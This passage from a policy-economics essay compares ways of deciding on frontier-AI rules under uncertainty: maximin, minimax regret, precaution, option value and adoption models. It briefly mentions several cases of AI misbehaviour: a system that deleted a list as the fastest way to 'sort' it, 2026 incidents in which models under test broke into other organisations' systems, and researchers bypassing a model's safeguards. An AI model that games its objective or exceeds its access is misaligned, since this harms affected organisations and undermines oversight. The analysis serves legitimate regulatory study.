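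A stronger version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, not the public. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, traces this version to a 1998 meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin, where 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists agreed on it. Their statement doesn't mention cost, and it covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, not just serious or irreversible ones. Under this version, frontier AI developers would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The later stage of Hassabis's plan has this structure.

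The strictest version of the precautionary principle also sets a standard of proof. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a Senate committee that a risky activity should wait until science "shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto notes that this standard is stricter than the one used in criminal courts. No pre-deployment test could meet it, because a clean result cannot rule out a rare harm. For frontier models, this version therefore amounts to a ban.

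Requiring every proponent to prove that no damage will occur would also block many precautions. Nobody can prove, for example, that a testing rule won't backfire, so the rule's sponsors would fail to meet the requirement, just as developers would.

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. Even if states have this duty, they could try to meet it with a reporting rule, a testing rule or a ban, so officials would still need a way to choose between them.

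### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin is a way to avoid the worst case without estimating probabilities. The analyst finds the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With the example rule, the worst outcome is a loss of $10 billion a year, if the rule backfires. Without it, the worst outcome is a loss of $43 billion, in the large-harm state, so an analyst using maximin would choose the rule.

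The answer reverses if the analyst applies maximin to net benefits. The rule's worst net benefit is −$10 billion, while doing nothing has a net benefit of zero in every state because it is the baseline. The analyst would therefore reject the rule.

Comparing total outcomes is more defensible than measuring everything against "no rule", which leaves out the $43 billion loss that could occur without the rule. The result of measuring against a baseline also depends on whether the rule is already in force. Suppose it is, and the analyst uses it as the baseline. Abolishing it would gain $10 billion in the backfire state and lose $40 billion in the large-harm state, so maximin would keep the rule, even though the same method would reject it if it had not yet been adopted. Expected value avoids this problem because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages.

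Minimax regret also avoids it. Regret is the gap between what a government gets and the best it could have got in the state that turns out to be real. If the government adopts the rule and the rule backfires, the regret is $10 billion. If it does nothing and the large-harm state is real, the regret is $40 billion. Adopting the rule has the smaller maximum regret, so minimax regret favours it.

The table compares the methods, with amounts in billions of dollars a year. The last column shows the highest cost at which the rule would still pass under each method, assuming the harms stay the same.

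| Method | With the rule | Without the rule | Choice | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of total outcomes | −3.7 | −5.5 | Rule | 4.8 |
| Minimax regret | 10 | 40 | Rule | 18 |
| Maximin, total outcomes | −10 | −43 | Rule | 36 |
| Maximin, net benefits | −10 | 0 | No rule | None |

Three methods give the same result at the assumed cost of $3 billion, but their results would differ for a more expensive rule. At a cost of $35 billion a year, maximin on total outcomes would still lead to adoption, although by the analysts' own probabilities the rule would lose about $30 billion a year on average.

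Maximin on total outcomes also depends on what the analyst includes in the totals. Suppose the models in the large-harm state are so useful that they add $50 billion a year, with or without the rule. The worst outcome without the rule is then the $4 billion loss in the moderate-harm state, while the worst outcome with the rule is still a $10 billion loss. Maximin now rejects the rule, even though the rule prevents as much harm as before. Regret stays at $10 billion and $40 billion because the extra $50 billion is added to both options. Very capable models would probably bring larger benefits as well as larger harms, which is a practical reason to prefer minimax regret for frontier AI.

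But under minimax regret, adding an option can change the government's choice even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the government also considers a subsidy for faster releases. It would gain $35 billion a year in the two states where the rule only loses money, change nothing in the moderate-harm state, and increase the loss in the large-harm state to $50 billion. The largest regret is now $40 billion for doing nothing, $45 billion for the rule and $47 billion for the subsidy. By this criterion the government should do nothing, although it would have chosen the rule before the subsidy was added. An impact assessment has to list alternatives, so a lobbyist could change the result by adding one.

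### When maximin makes sense

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) sets out the best-known defence of maximin, by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought the rule suited only situations where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options almost impossible to accept.

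Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, used these conditions to build a version of the precautionary principle. In his illustration, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take option B, because the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. Otherwise, anyone could defeat a proposal by imagining a worse disaster, since maximin gives a one-in-a-billion outcome the same weight as a likely one. This requirement reintroduces a rough judgement of probability, because calling a scenario unrealistic means judging it very unlikely.

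Writing about nuclear power in 1983, Jon Elster defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. His defense applies when the chooser can identify the worst case and the options have equally good best cases.

The example rule meets only some of these conditions. Expert estimates run from 1% to 19%, so there is no reliable probability. The best outcome is zero without the rule and −$3 billion with it, so the government gives up fairly little by adopting the rule. But a loss of $43 billion is about 0.2% of a year's consumption in the $20 trillion economy used earlier, which is painful but not unacceptable. The case for maximin would be stronger if the $43 billion were an average that included a small chance of ruin. The conditions also fit a short review much better than a ban, because a ban gives up most of what a new model could offer.

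According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), many of frontier AI's possible harms and benefits are "not yet imagined". The paper contrasts this with new medicines, where researchers usually know what could go wrong and where to look. Not being able to list every outcome strengthens the case for caution, but it also undermines maximin, which requires the analyst to know the worst case.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* describes a way to allow for surprises, in which the analyst adds a state for everything nobody has thought of and gives it a weight. The safer option is better if this weight times its advantage when a surprise happens is greater than the riskier option's advantage in the known states. By the lower expert's estimate, the example rule loses about $2 billion a year in the known states. If surprises have a weight of 5%, the rule has to do about $40 billion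 a year better than no rule when one occurs. That would be hard for a testing rule to achieve, because testers mostly look for dangers they already expect. The rule could also cause unpleasant surprises.

### Sunstein's objections and the replies

Sunstein accepts that Knightian uncertainty exists and that maximin can be rational, but he objects to using it every time probabilities are unknown, partly because of the cost. If removing the risk of a catastrophe cost almost nothing, everyone would agree to do it without needing a principle, but real precautions are expensive. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many less extreme hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on preventing the catastrophes and have nothing left for the hazards it could foresee. Maximin would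 justify spending $36 billion a year on the example rule, and 20 such rules would cost $720 billion a year.

The objection is much weaker against a cheap measure than against a long pause in development. A quarterly reporting rule that costs the whole industry a few million dollars a year leaves plenty of money for dealing with other hazards.

Sunstein also worries that removing the worst cases of AI could remove "miracles", meaning extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In one of his examples, a new technology has a best case of $2 billion a year in net benefits and a worst case of −$10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid a loss that would be trivial for a large country. When options have similar downsides but one has a far better upside, Sunstein thinks a regulator might sensibly choose by the best case instead.

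The law professor Daniel Farber had already proposed a remedy for this. In *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012), he suggests giving weight to both the best and the worst expected result that credible models produce. With α as the weight on the worst:

score = α × worst expected result + (1 − α) × best expected result

An α of 1 gives maximin, and a lower α gives more weight to the best case. The two experts' estimates can stand in for Farber's models. Without the example rule, the expected total is −$9.3 billion a year by the higher estimate of danger and −$1.8 billion by the lower one. With the rule, the total is between −$3.8 billion and −$3.6 billion. The rule scores better if α is above about 0.26, so even a fairly optimistic minister would adopt it.

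α measures an attitude rather than a probability, and Farber thinks politicians and the public can understand it. They need to ask only which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how optimistic to be in balancing them. But officials could pick the α that gives the answer they want. Farber suggests that an oversight agency such as OMB could supply benchmarks, which would at least make different departments' optimism comparable.

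Sunstein's remaining objection is that a precaution can create uncertain risks of its own. Kaivanto's example is the effort to protect the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced the gases that were destroying it with substitutes, some of which proved toxic in animal tests. The substitutes also contributed to global warming, and they could cost many times as much, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. An AI testing rule could drive work abroad, delay defenders or cause an accident during a test.

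This is a good reason to examine the precaution's worst case as well as the technology's. Comparing total outcomes includes both for the example rule, and the backfire is the smaller danger. But if both options could end in human extinction, their worst cases are equally bad and maximin gives no answer. Minimax regret gives no answer either if the rule would cause extinction in one state of the world and prevent it in another.

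Economists have also objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that risk aversion applies to known odds, which don't exist under Knightian uncertainty. Other economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that such uncertainty exists, because people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers also imply probabilities, but nobody would take those as facts about the world. The same reply applies to the minister in the previous section whose rejection of the example rule implied a probability below 5.8%.

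One common way to handle missing probabilities is to treat every state as equally likely. For the example rule, this gives a mean net benefit of +$7 billion a year. But if the analyst splits the backfire state into four, one for each country to which developers might move, the mean falls to −$0.3 billion, even though nothing about the world has changed. This supports Sunstein's view that the method is arbitrary.

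He thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, since officials can often say that a probability lies between, say, 1% and 5%. If that were the range for the large-harm state, expected value would be enough to reject the example rule, because every figure in the range is below the switching value. Precaution has a separate role only when the range includes the switching value, as it does for the example rule, or when nobody can give a range.

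Sunstein advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much society gives up by avoiding it. He cites experiments in which most people, when asked how to distribute income, chose the highest average income that still guaranteed everyone a minimum. A government could treat risk the same way. If it refused to accept any outcome worse than −$20 billion a year, only the example rule would qualify. If its limit were −$50 billion, both options would qualify, and it would choose the one with the higher average outcome.

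Despite his objections, Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as a possible case. He accepts that society may end up with too many precautions as a result.

### The case for precaution in *Lawfare*

Some critics of AI regulation draw the opposite lesson from uncertainty. The newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, written by computer scientists, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024), a reply in *Lawfare* by the law professor Matthew Tokson, argues that this principle would rule out much existing law, and that governments already act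 on risks from pandemics and climate change that they can only estimate. Tokson recommends maximin for technologies that carry a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and he considers AI a prime example.

Tokson relies partly on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The survey Jones cites shows how much such a result can depend on how the question is worded.

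He also defends the estimates. A forecaster can break extinction into steps, use history to estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. Computers already beat people at chess and many other tasks, which is some evidence about whether AI will surpass human abilities generally. Existing systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend. For example, one system deleted a list because that was the fastest way to sort it. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

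These precedents make it hard to dismiss the danger as fantasy, but they don't narrow the estimate much. If a forecaster could defend any probability from 10% to 90% for each of three steps, the combined probability would range from 0.1% to 73%. The two halves of Tokson's argument also conflict. If the experts' 10% is a sound estimate, a government can use expected value and doesn't need maximin. If it isn't, he can't use the survey to show that the risk is substantial. His argument works best as a reply to people who want to wait for exact numbers, since a government has some reason to act now whether or not the estimate is sound.

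Tokson concedes that regulation could still be unjustified if the benefits it impedes are likely to outweigh the harms. He supported SB 1047 as a first step. The California bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, but the governor vetoed it 13 days after the article appeared. The state's current law, SB 53, came later.

### The innovation principle and Kaivanto's model

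Since 2013 a group of European companies has campaigned for an "innovation principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle. Officials would fully assess and address the effect of any new rule on innovation under this principle. The European Commission adopted a version of it as a tool for designing laws. In the United States, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, went further in 2019 and urged policymakers to reject precaution for AI, so that speculative concerns would not hold back concrete benefits.

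Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, argues that the mild forms of the innovation principle and the precautionary principle are compatible. A regulator can make two mistakes, stopping something harmless or allowing something harmful. The innovation principle emphasizes the losses from the first mistake, and the precautionary principle emphasizes the losses from the second. A regulator who counts both losses in full satisfies both principles. The strong forms conflict because each treats one of the mistakes as infinitely bad, which rules out any trade-off.

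His model, set out in a working paper that referees have not reviewed, borrows from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for deciding whether a faint radar signal is a plane or noise. It compares the two expected costs:

cost ratio = (probability of no harm × cost of wrongly intervening) / (probability of harm × cost of wrongly allowing)

The regulator also sees a score that summarises the scientific evidence. Scores average 0 for harmless technologies and d′ for harmful ones, and both kinds scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1. A larger d′ therefore means that the evidence separates them better. The regulator does best by intervening whenever the score is above a threshold x*:

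x* = ln(cost ratio) / d′ + d′ / 2

If wrongly allowing a technology would do far more harm than wrongly stopping it, the threshold for intervening is so low that practically any score will exceed it. Waiting for the evidence is then pointless, and the regulator should intervene at once, which Kaivanto calls a red light. If wrongly stopping the technology would do far more harm, practically no score could justify intervention, and the light is green. Between these extremes the evidence matters, and the light is amber, which means the regulator should wait and monitor.

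The table applies his formula with an invented tolerance, treating the evidence as irrelevant if it has less than a 1% chance of changing the decision. The second column gives the chance that a harmful technology scores higher than a harmless one.

| d′ | Harmful one scores higher | Red light if ratio is below | Green light if ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.62 | 1.6 |
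| 1 | 76% | 0.06 | 17 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.0013 | 770 |

For the example rule, wrongly adopting it has an expected cost of $2.5 billion a year, from the two states in which it loses money. Wrongly rejecting it has an expected cost of $4.3 billion a year, from the other two states. The ratio of the first cost to the second is 0.58. With very weak evidence (a d′ of 0.2), this ratio is just low enough for a red light, so the government should adopt the rule now. With a d′ of 1, the government should wait and monitor.

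The two experts would get ratios of 3.8 and 0.29. With weak evidence, the expert who puts the probability of the large-harm state at 1% sees a green light, and the one who puts it at 19% sees a red light. With better evidence, both see amber. Kaivanto expects this kind of polarisation when the public stops trusting science, because people who think the evidence is worthless have no reason to wait for it.

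The model requires a regulator to name a specific intervention, because the cost of a mistake depends on what the government would do. It also includes risks that the precaution creates, which raise the ratio and make a red light less likely. After a red light, the regulator still has to choose the intervention with the highest net benefit and drop any whose net benefit is negative. Precaution of this kind is closer to cost-benefit analysis than to maximin, and it needs the probabilities that people facing Knightian uncertainty say they lack. Kaivanto admits that interest groups would fight over every input. The label "wait" is also imprecise for the amber zone, because the basic model covers a single date. Strictly, a regulator in that zone would follow whatever the evidence shows now.

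### Why general-purpose models fit sandboxes badly

For the amber zone, Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries a product on a limited scale, usually for about six months, while the regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea in 2016, and 142 sandboxes were active worldwide by 2024. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one for AI. A sandbox limits how much damage a mistake can do, which keeps the cost ratio out of the red zone. It also gives the regulator better evidence and a clearer idea of what each mistake would cost.

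That works for a product with a known use, such as software that reads X-rays. The regulator can list the consequences of wrongly approving or wrongly blocking the software. Kaivanto argues that nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model, because its uses are open-ended. Careless users may misuse it, criminals may combine it with other tools, and an AI assistant with internet access could reach any connected system. Some models also run on a user's own computer, so they cross borders easily. In early 2025 he found no sandbox that explicitly covered such models.

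The incidents of 2026, in which AI models under test broke into other organisations' systems, support his doubts about containment. But he shows only that his theoretical model cannot justify a sandbox for a general-purpose AI model, and he leaves open whether another theory could. A regulator can also test for one danger, such as help with a biological weapon, without listing every use of the AI model. It is harder to judge from such a test that the AI model is safe in general. A sandbox for X-ray software comes much closer to supporting that judgement about the software.

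### Worst regret and the allocation of computing power

Minimax regret has also been used in the debate over how AI companies should divide their computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that splits its chips between making models more capable, making them safer, and serving customers. At "full speed", those uses get 50%, 5% and 45% of the chips, and the company's AI goes from automating its programmers' work to outperforming top human experts in 18 months. The main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way, an estimate from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Gan treats this as the upper end of a range and also runs the model at 25%.

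A regulator has to set the shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive than expected, or its lessons stop applying as models get stronger. In others, the danger continues after the 18 months, or safety work also speeds up capability research, which Gan calls spillover. In every case, the policy must not delay progress by more than 12 months or deprive customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best shares the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge. Gan looks for the shares that make the largest regret across the 13 possibilities as small as possible.

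If customers can use all the freed computing power once the race is over, the answer is to leave capability research at 50%, raise safety research to 14.5% and take the difference from customers. The worst regret is then 5.9 percentage points. Nearly all of the regret comes from spillover, which occurs when safety work also speeds up progress. Customers then lose less than the regulator allowed for, so an informed regulator would have done more safety research. In the ten possibilities without spillover, the regret is zero to two decimal places, so not knowing how productive safety research will be adds almost no regret. Finding out whether spillover exists would cut the worst regret to zero, but finding out whether safety research is weak would leave it unchanged.

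If customers cannot use the freed computing power, capability research's share should also fall, to 41%. The worst regret is then 4.9 points, compared with 8.9 if only customers' share falls.

A policy with low regret can still carry a high risk of catastrophe. The policy that customers fund leaves a 58% chance in the baseline case, and 99% if the danger continues afterwards. Its regret is tiny in the second case only because no affordable policy does much better. Maximin would lead to practically the same shares, because they are also the best available, to within rounding, in the most dangerous of the 13 possibilities.

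Gan's probabilities describe an assumed scenario, not a forecast, and the model covers a single company whose rivals appear only as a deadline. Gan also warns that the policies could rank differently if regret were measured by the underlying hazard instead of by probability, because differences in probability shrink as the probability approaches 100%. The finding about spillover is more useful to a regulator than any of the percentages, because it gives the government a reason to investigate, before setting a rule, whether work that companies label as safety research also makes their models more capable.

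## Deciding by option value

The government can put off a decision, or adopt a rule and drop it if it fails, but the analysis so far has assumed that it chooses once, using what it knows at the time. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. American agencies already have to consider deferring a decision when data are lacking, and economists worked out in the 1970s how to value deferral.

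### The formula from 1974

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied how to manage natural areas when nobody knows how much future generations will value them. An owner who preserves a tract of land today can still develop it later, but an owner who develops it today cannot restore it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. Let P be the benefit of having the land preserved in the second period and D the benefit of having it developed. E stands for the average over possible futures, and max for the larger of two numbers:

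option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The first term is the owner's expected value from learning the facts before choosing. The second is their expected value from choosing now, based on averages. The difference is never negative, just as the value of a test is never negative before its costs are subtracted.

Suppose the land will be worth 100 if developed and either 0 or 180, with equal probability, if preserved. Preservation is worth 90 on average, so an owner who compares only the averages will develop. If the owner waits to learn what preservation is worth, they will get 100 half the time and 180 the other half, an average of 140. The option value is 40, so developing today makes sense only if it brings in at least 40 more than preservation does in the first period.

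Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion about a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. An analyst who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will approve irreversible projects too often, even if society doesn't mind risk. The OECD notes that the argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Without all three, waiting has no option value.

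Arrow and Fisher called their concept "quasi-option value" because economists already used "option value" for something else. Someone who might visit a national park in 20 years may pay today to make sure it stays open. In the older sense, option value is the amount by which that payment exceeds the expected value of the visit. It depends on how the person feels about risk, it can be negative, and it would exist even if nobody learned anything new. Quasi-option value matters more for a rule on frontier models because the main reason to delay is to learn.

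### What Dixit and Pindyck added

In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to companies. A company that could build a factory holds something like a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option. The company should therefore build now only if the factory's expected value exceeds its cost and building now is better than waiting for more information before deciding.

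Dixit and Pindyck measure option value by comparing the best plan when the company can postpone with the best plan when it must decide now or never. Fisher argues that this is formally the same as the 1974 measure. Traeger (2014) shows in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that the two differ. The 1974 measure captures what learning is worth to someone who has kept the choice open, while Dixit and Pindyck's captures the value of keeping it open, minus what the delay costs.

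*Valuation and Appraisal Techniques for DTI Policies and Projects* (Bulkley and Foreman-Peck, 2005), a report for the British trade department, advises officials to include option value in the net benefit instead of treating it as a rival method. It suggests drawing a decision tree that shows when each decision can be made and what officials will know by then. In one of its examples, a government delays formal regulation until it sees whether a voluntary industry code works. The report adds that the threat of a law may make the industry write a better code.

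### The example rule over five years

Suppose the example rule lasts five years, each year has the same four possible net benefits as before, and everyone learns at the end of the first year which state is real. The table shows the average undiscounted results in billions of dollars.

| Decision | Year 1 | Years 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt it permanently | 1.8 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
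| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Adopt it now, with a binding review | 1.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 |

A government that waits will adopt the rule only in the two states where it has a net benefit. Averaged over all four states, that is worth 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 40, or $4.3 billion a year, for four years. A binding review, which ends the rule if its costs exceed its benefits, brings the same gain plus the first year's $1.8 billion.

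The permanent rule passes the expected-value test, but it is worth about half as much as waiting. The option value in the 1974 sense is $10 billion (17.2 − 7.2), the average loss the government avoids by not having the rule in the two losing states. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is lower, at $8.2 billion, because the government also gives up the first year's gain by waiting.

These results assume that the state becomes known whether or not the rule is in force. If only official tests can reveal it, the government learns nothing by waiting a year. If it waits and then adopts the rule permanently, it gets $7.2 billion, less than if it had adopted the rule permanently at the start. It could still run a trial in the second year, but the late start would cut the trial's value from $19.0 billion to $14.7 billion.

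One year may also be too short to settle the question. If the chance of learning the state is c, waiting is worth 7.2 + 10c, so it is better than a permanent rule only if c is above 18%. A trial with the same chance of learning is worth 9.0 + 10c.

Suppose the large-harm state has a probability of 4%, so the rule loses money on average. A one-year trial loses $0.75 billion at first but gains about $6.9 billion over the five years, because the government keeps the rule only if it works. Waiting gains about $7.7 billion if the government learns as much that way. If it learns nothing by waiting, the trial is the only way to get most of that gain.

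A trial can also be acceptable to people who disagree about the danger. If the state can be learned only by putting the rule into effect, a permanent rule has a positive average net benefit when the probability of the large-harm state is above 5.8%, but a trial needs a probability above only about 0.6%. The two experts who put that probability at 1% and 19% should therefore both accept a trial. The expert who puts it at 1% would expect the trial to lose about $2 billion in its first year and gain $0.9 billion overall. But for that expert, the trial is worth its cost only if there is at least a 69% chance that the first year will reveal the state.

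### Irreversible rules and irreversible harm

In the land example, only development is irreversible, but with a rule against pollution, both the damage and the spending to prevent it may be. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains that these two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions". Sunk compliance costs give a government a reason to wait in case the rule proves unnecessary, while permanent damage gives it a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

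Pindyck describes a hypothetical policy that costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and prevents an expected $2.5 billion of damage. In ten years, officials will learn whether the pollutant does half or one and a half times as much harm as they now expect. Waiting until then is better by $87 million, even though conventional analysis would recommend the policy now. If the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million.

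He then widens the uncertainty in the original case, so that the harm per ton is either zero or twice the current estimate. The advantage of waiting rises to $506 million, because waiting saves money only when the policy turns out to be unnecessary, and the best case is now better. The worst case is also worse, but with the average unchanged, its severity doesn't enter the calculation.

Suppose that adopting the example rule also requires a one-off payment for laboratories and staff. A government that waits avoids this payment in the 60% of cases where it decides against the rule. If the government would learn as much by waiting as it would from a trial, the trial is better only when the payment is below $3 billion.

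Irreversible harm, by contrast, favors acting sooner. If a dangerous model leaks during the year of waiting, a later rule cannot recall the copies. If a year's delay in the large-harm state makes more than about 48% of the later harm impossible to prevent, even the permanent rule is better than waiting. A government that cites option value as a reason to wait therefore has to explain why it thinks the rule is harder to undo than the harm.

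### Whether society learns from time or from use

Two economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions about delay, mostly because they assume different things about how people learn of a danger. Both models are about how fast society should adopt AI, and a testing rule would slow that adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, an economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The damage they do grows in proportion to how capable the technology has become. A sector should switch once:

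gain from switching now > chance of disaster soon × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

Society learns simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever come, and the probability falls at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster the probability is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

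The best plan is therefore to adopt the new technology slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman call this result surprising. Faster growth makes the technology more damaging if it goes wrong, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. By the paper's formula, faster growth brings the first adoption forward from about year 18 to year 9 and delays only the later stages.

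The result depends on the damage being large. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the output from the new technology, faster growth leads to faster adoption. In either case, private companies adopt the technology too early if they ignore part of the harm. A tax on use can correct this if the government can set a different rate for each sector. If it can't, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen can help.

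The long timetable should not guide policy on frontier models. It comes largely from the assumption that a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. If the average were two years, the same formula would give full adoption in about 12 years instead of 40. The model also doesn't work if the technology grows faster than the 4% discount rate, so it cannot represent the 10% growth that Jones considers. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

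In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that harm shows up only if people use AI, and that more use makes it more likely to show up. He calls the alternative "lab learning", where society can discover the danger without using the technology, as it in effect can in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Gans's model has two periods, and the table shows how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI without learning anything, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

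| How society learns | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| From time or laboratory work | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 5, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If use reveals the harm and society can then stop, the limit rises to about 32%, because the knowledge is worth an expected loss in the first period. If adoption is irreversible, someone who puts the probability at 15% should start with about 73% adoption instead of 100%, and someone who puts it at 21% should start with about 47% instead of none. (These figures come from the model's payoffs.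 Some formulas in the January 2024 manuscript don't match them, including one with a sign error.)

The better model depends on the harm. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity, which he compares to problems that earlier information technology caused. It is hard to predict in a laboratory how millions of students will use a chatbot, so watching real use makes sense. But his model assumes that society survives the first period and can act on what it learns. If an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon, society might learn this from an attack, whereas testers can check for the ability before release.

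The bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards is a mixed case. It came to light only after release, which supports Gans, but through researchers rather than an attack. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption might help society learn, and suggest experiments in a few sectors as a topic for future work. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Both positions leave room for a limited release, so they are closer on policy than their models suggest. Neither paper measures how quickly society learns in practice.

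Gans also finds that preparing for harm partly replaces learning from use. If a government has invested in cybersecurity or retraining, a mistake does less harm, so there is less reason to rush adoption to discover it. In a later working paper, Gans concludes that rules applied after the fact, especially liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. This again requires that the harm be survivable and that someone be able to pay for it.

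### *Radical Optionality*

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, April 2026), the best-known attempt to build an AI policy on keeping options open, argues that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock assume that within ten years AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that nobody knows what form it will take, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that building the capacity to do so takes years.

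They recommend reporting and transparency duties, followed by audits, whistleblower protection, government testing, better security against theft, and far more hiring of technical experts. They also propose a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency. They oppose federal laws that would cancel state AI rules before Congress has agreed on a replacement.

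If a government waits a year, learns that it needs the example rule, and then spends another year hiring testers, the rule works for only three years and the average gain falls from $17.2 billion to $12.9 billion. Having the testers ready in advance is therefore worth up to $4.3 billion. Winter and Bullock are right that a government that waits without preparing loses much of the benefit of waiting.

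They say their measures would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies, which is close to true for reporting. They describe the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule as roughly five companies each sending an email every few months. The official estimate of the industry's hours works out to 1,000 a year for each of five companies, which is far more than an email takes but still trivial for a frontier developer.

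The claim is weaker for the rest of the list. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are a heavier burden but don't estimate the cost. An auditor needs access to trade secrets, and a report that finds a problem may delay a release. The essay also supports government testing without estimating what a delay would cost if the tests became mandatory. Both the burden and the benefit grow as an agency moves from collecting information to acting on it.

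More boldly, they want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount of public money on keeping options open, and argue that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. That doesn't follow, because the effect could be small. A programme with a 5% chance of making the testers ready in time is worth at most 5% of $4.3 billion, or about $215 million. Spending $10 billion on a 5% chance of helping to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe would be worthwhile only if success lowered the probability of the catastrophe by at least 20 percentage points.

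Information also has a maximum value. A government that knew the true state at the start would gain $21.5 billion from the example rule over five years, compared with $9.0 billion from adopting it permanently without learning. No study of this rule could be worth more than the difference, $12.5 billion. A testing agency would inform many other decisions too, so its total value could be much higher, but each additional million dollars spent on it is justified only if it improves some decision. More funding also can't quickly increase the number of qualified experts.

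The essay's reasoning about spending is hard to reconcile with its reasoning about precaution. Winter and Bullock reject the argument that a tiny chance of infinite harm justifies strict rules, partly because such rules might not reduce the danger and AI might prevent a catastrophe. But a government could also misuse its new capacity, a risk they take seriously enough to leave broader emergency powers off their list. Their spending claim covers only measures that are likely to do more good than harm, so we can't infer from the large sums that a measure meets that condition.

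These objections don't undermine the essay's practical advice. According to Winter and Bullock, Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart. Spending more in the United States is justified if there is reason to think that the next few hundred million dollars would improve decisions worth billions.

### Keeping a rule reversible

The trial's advantage over waiting depends on how reliably the review ends a losing rule. If waiting would provide as much information as the trial, the review must end a losing rule at least 82% of the time for the trial to be worth more. If the state can be learned only by trying the rule, the review can be less reliable.

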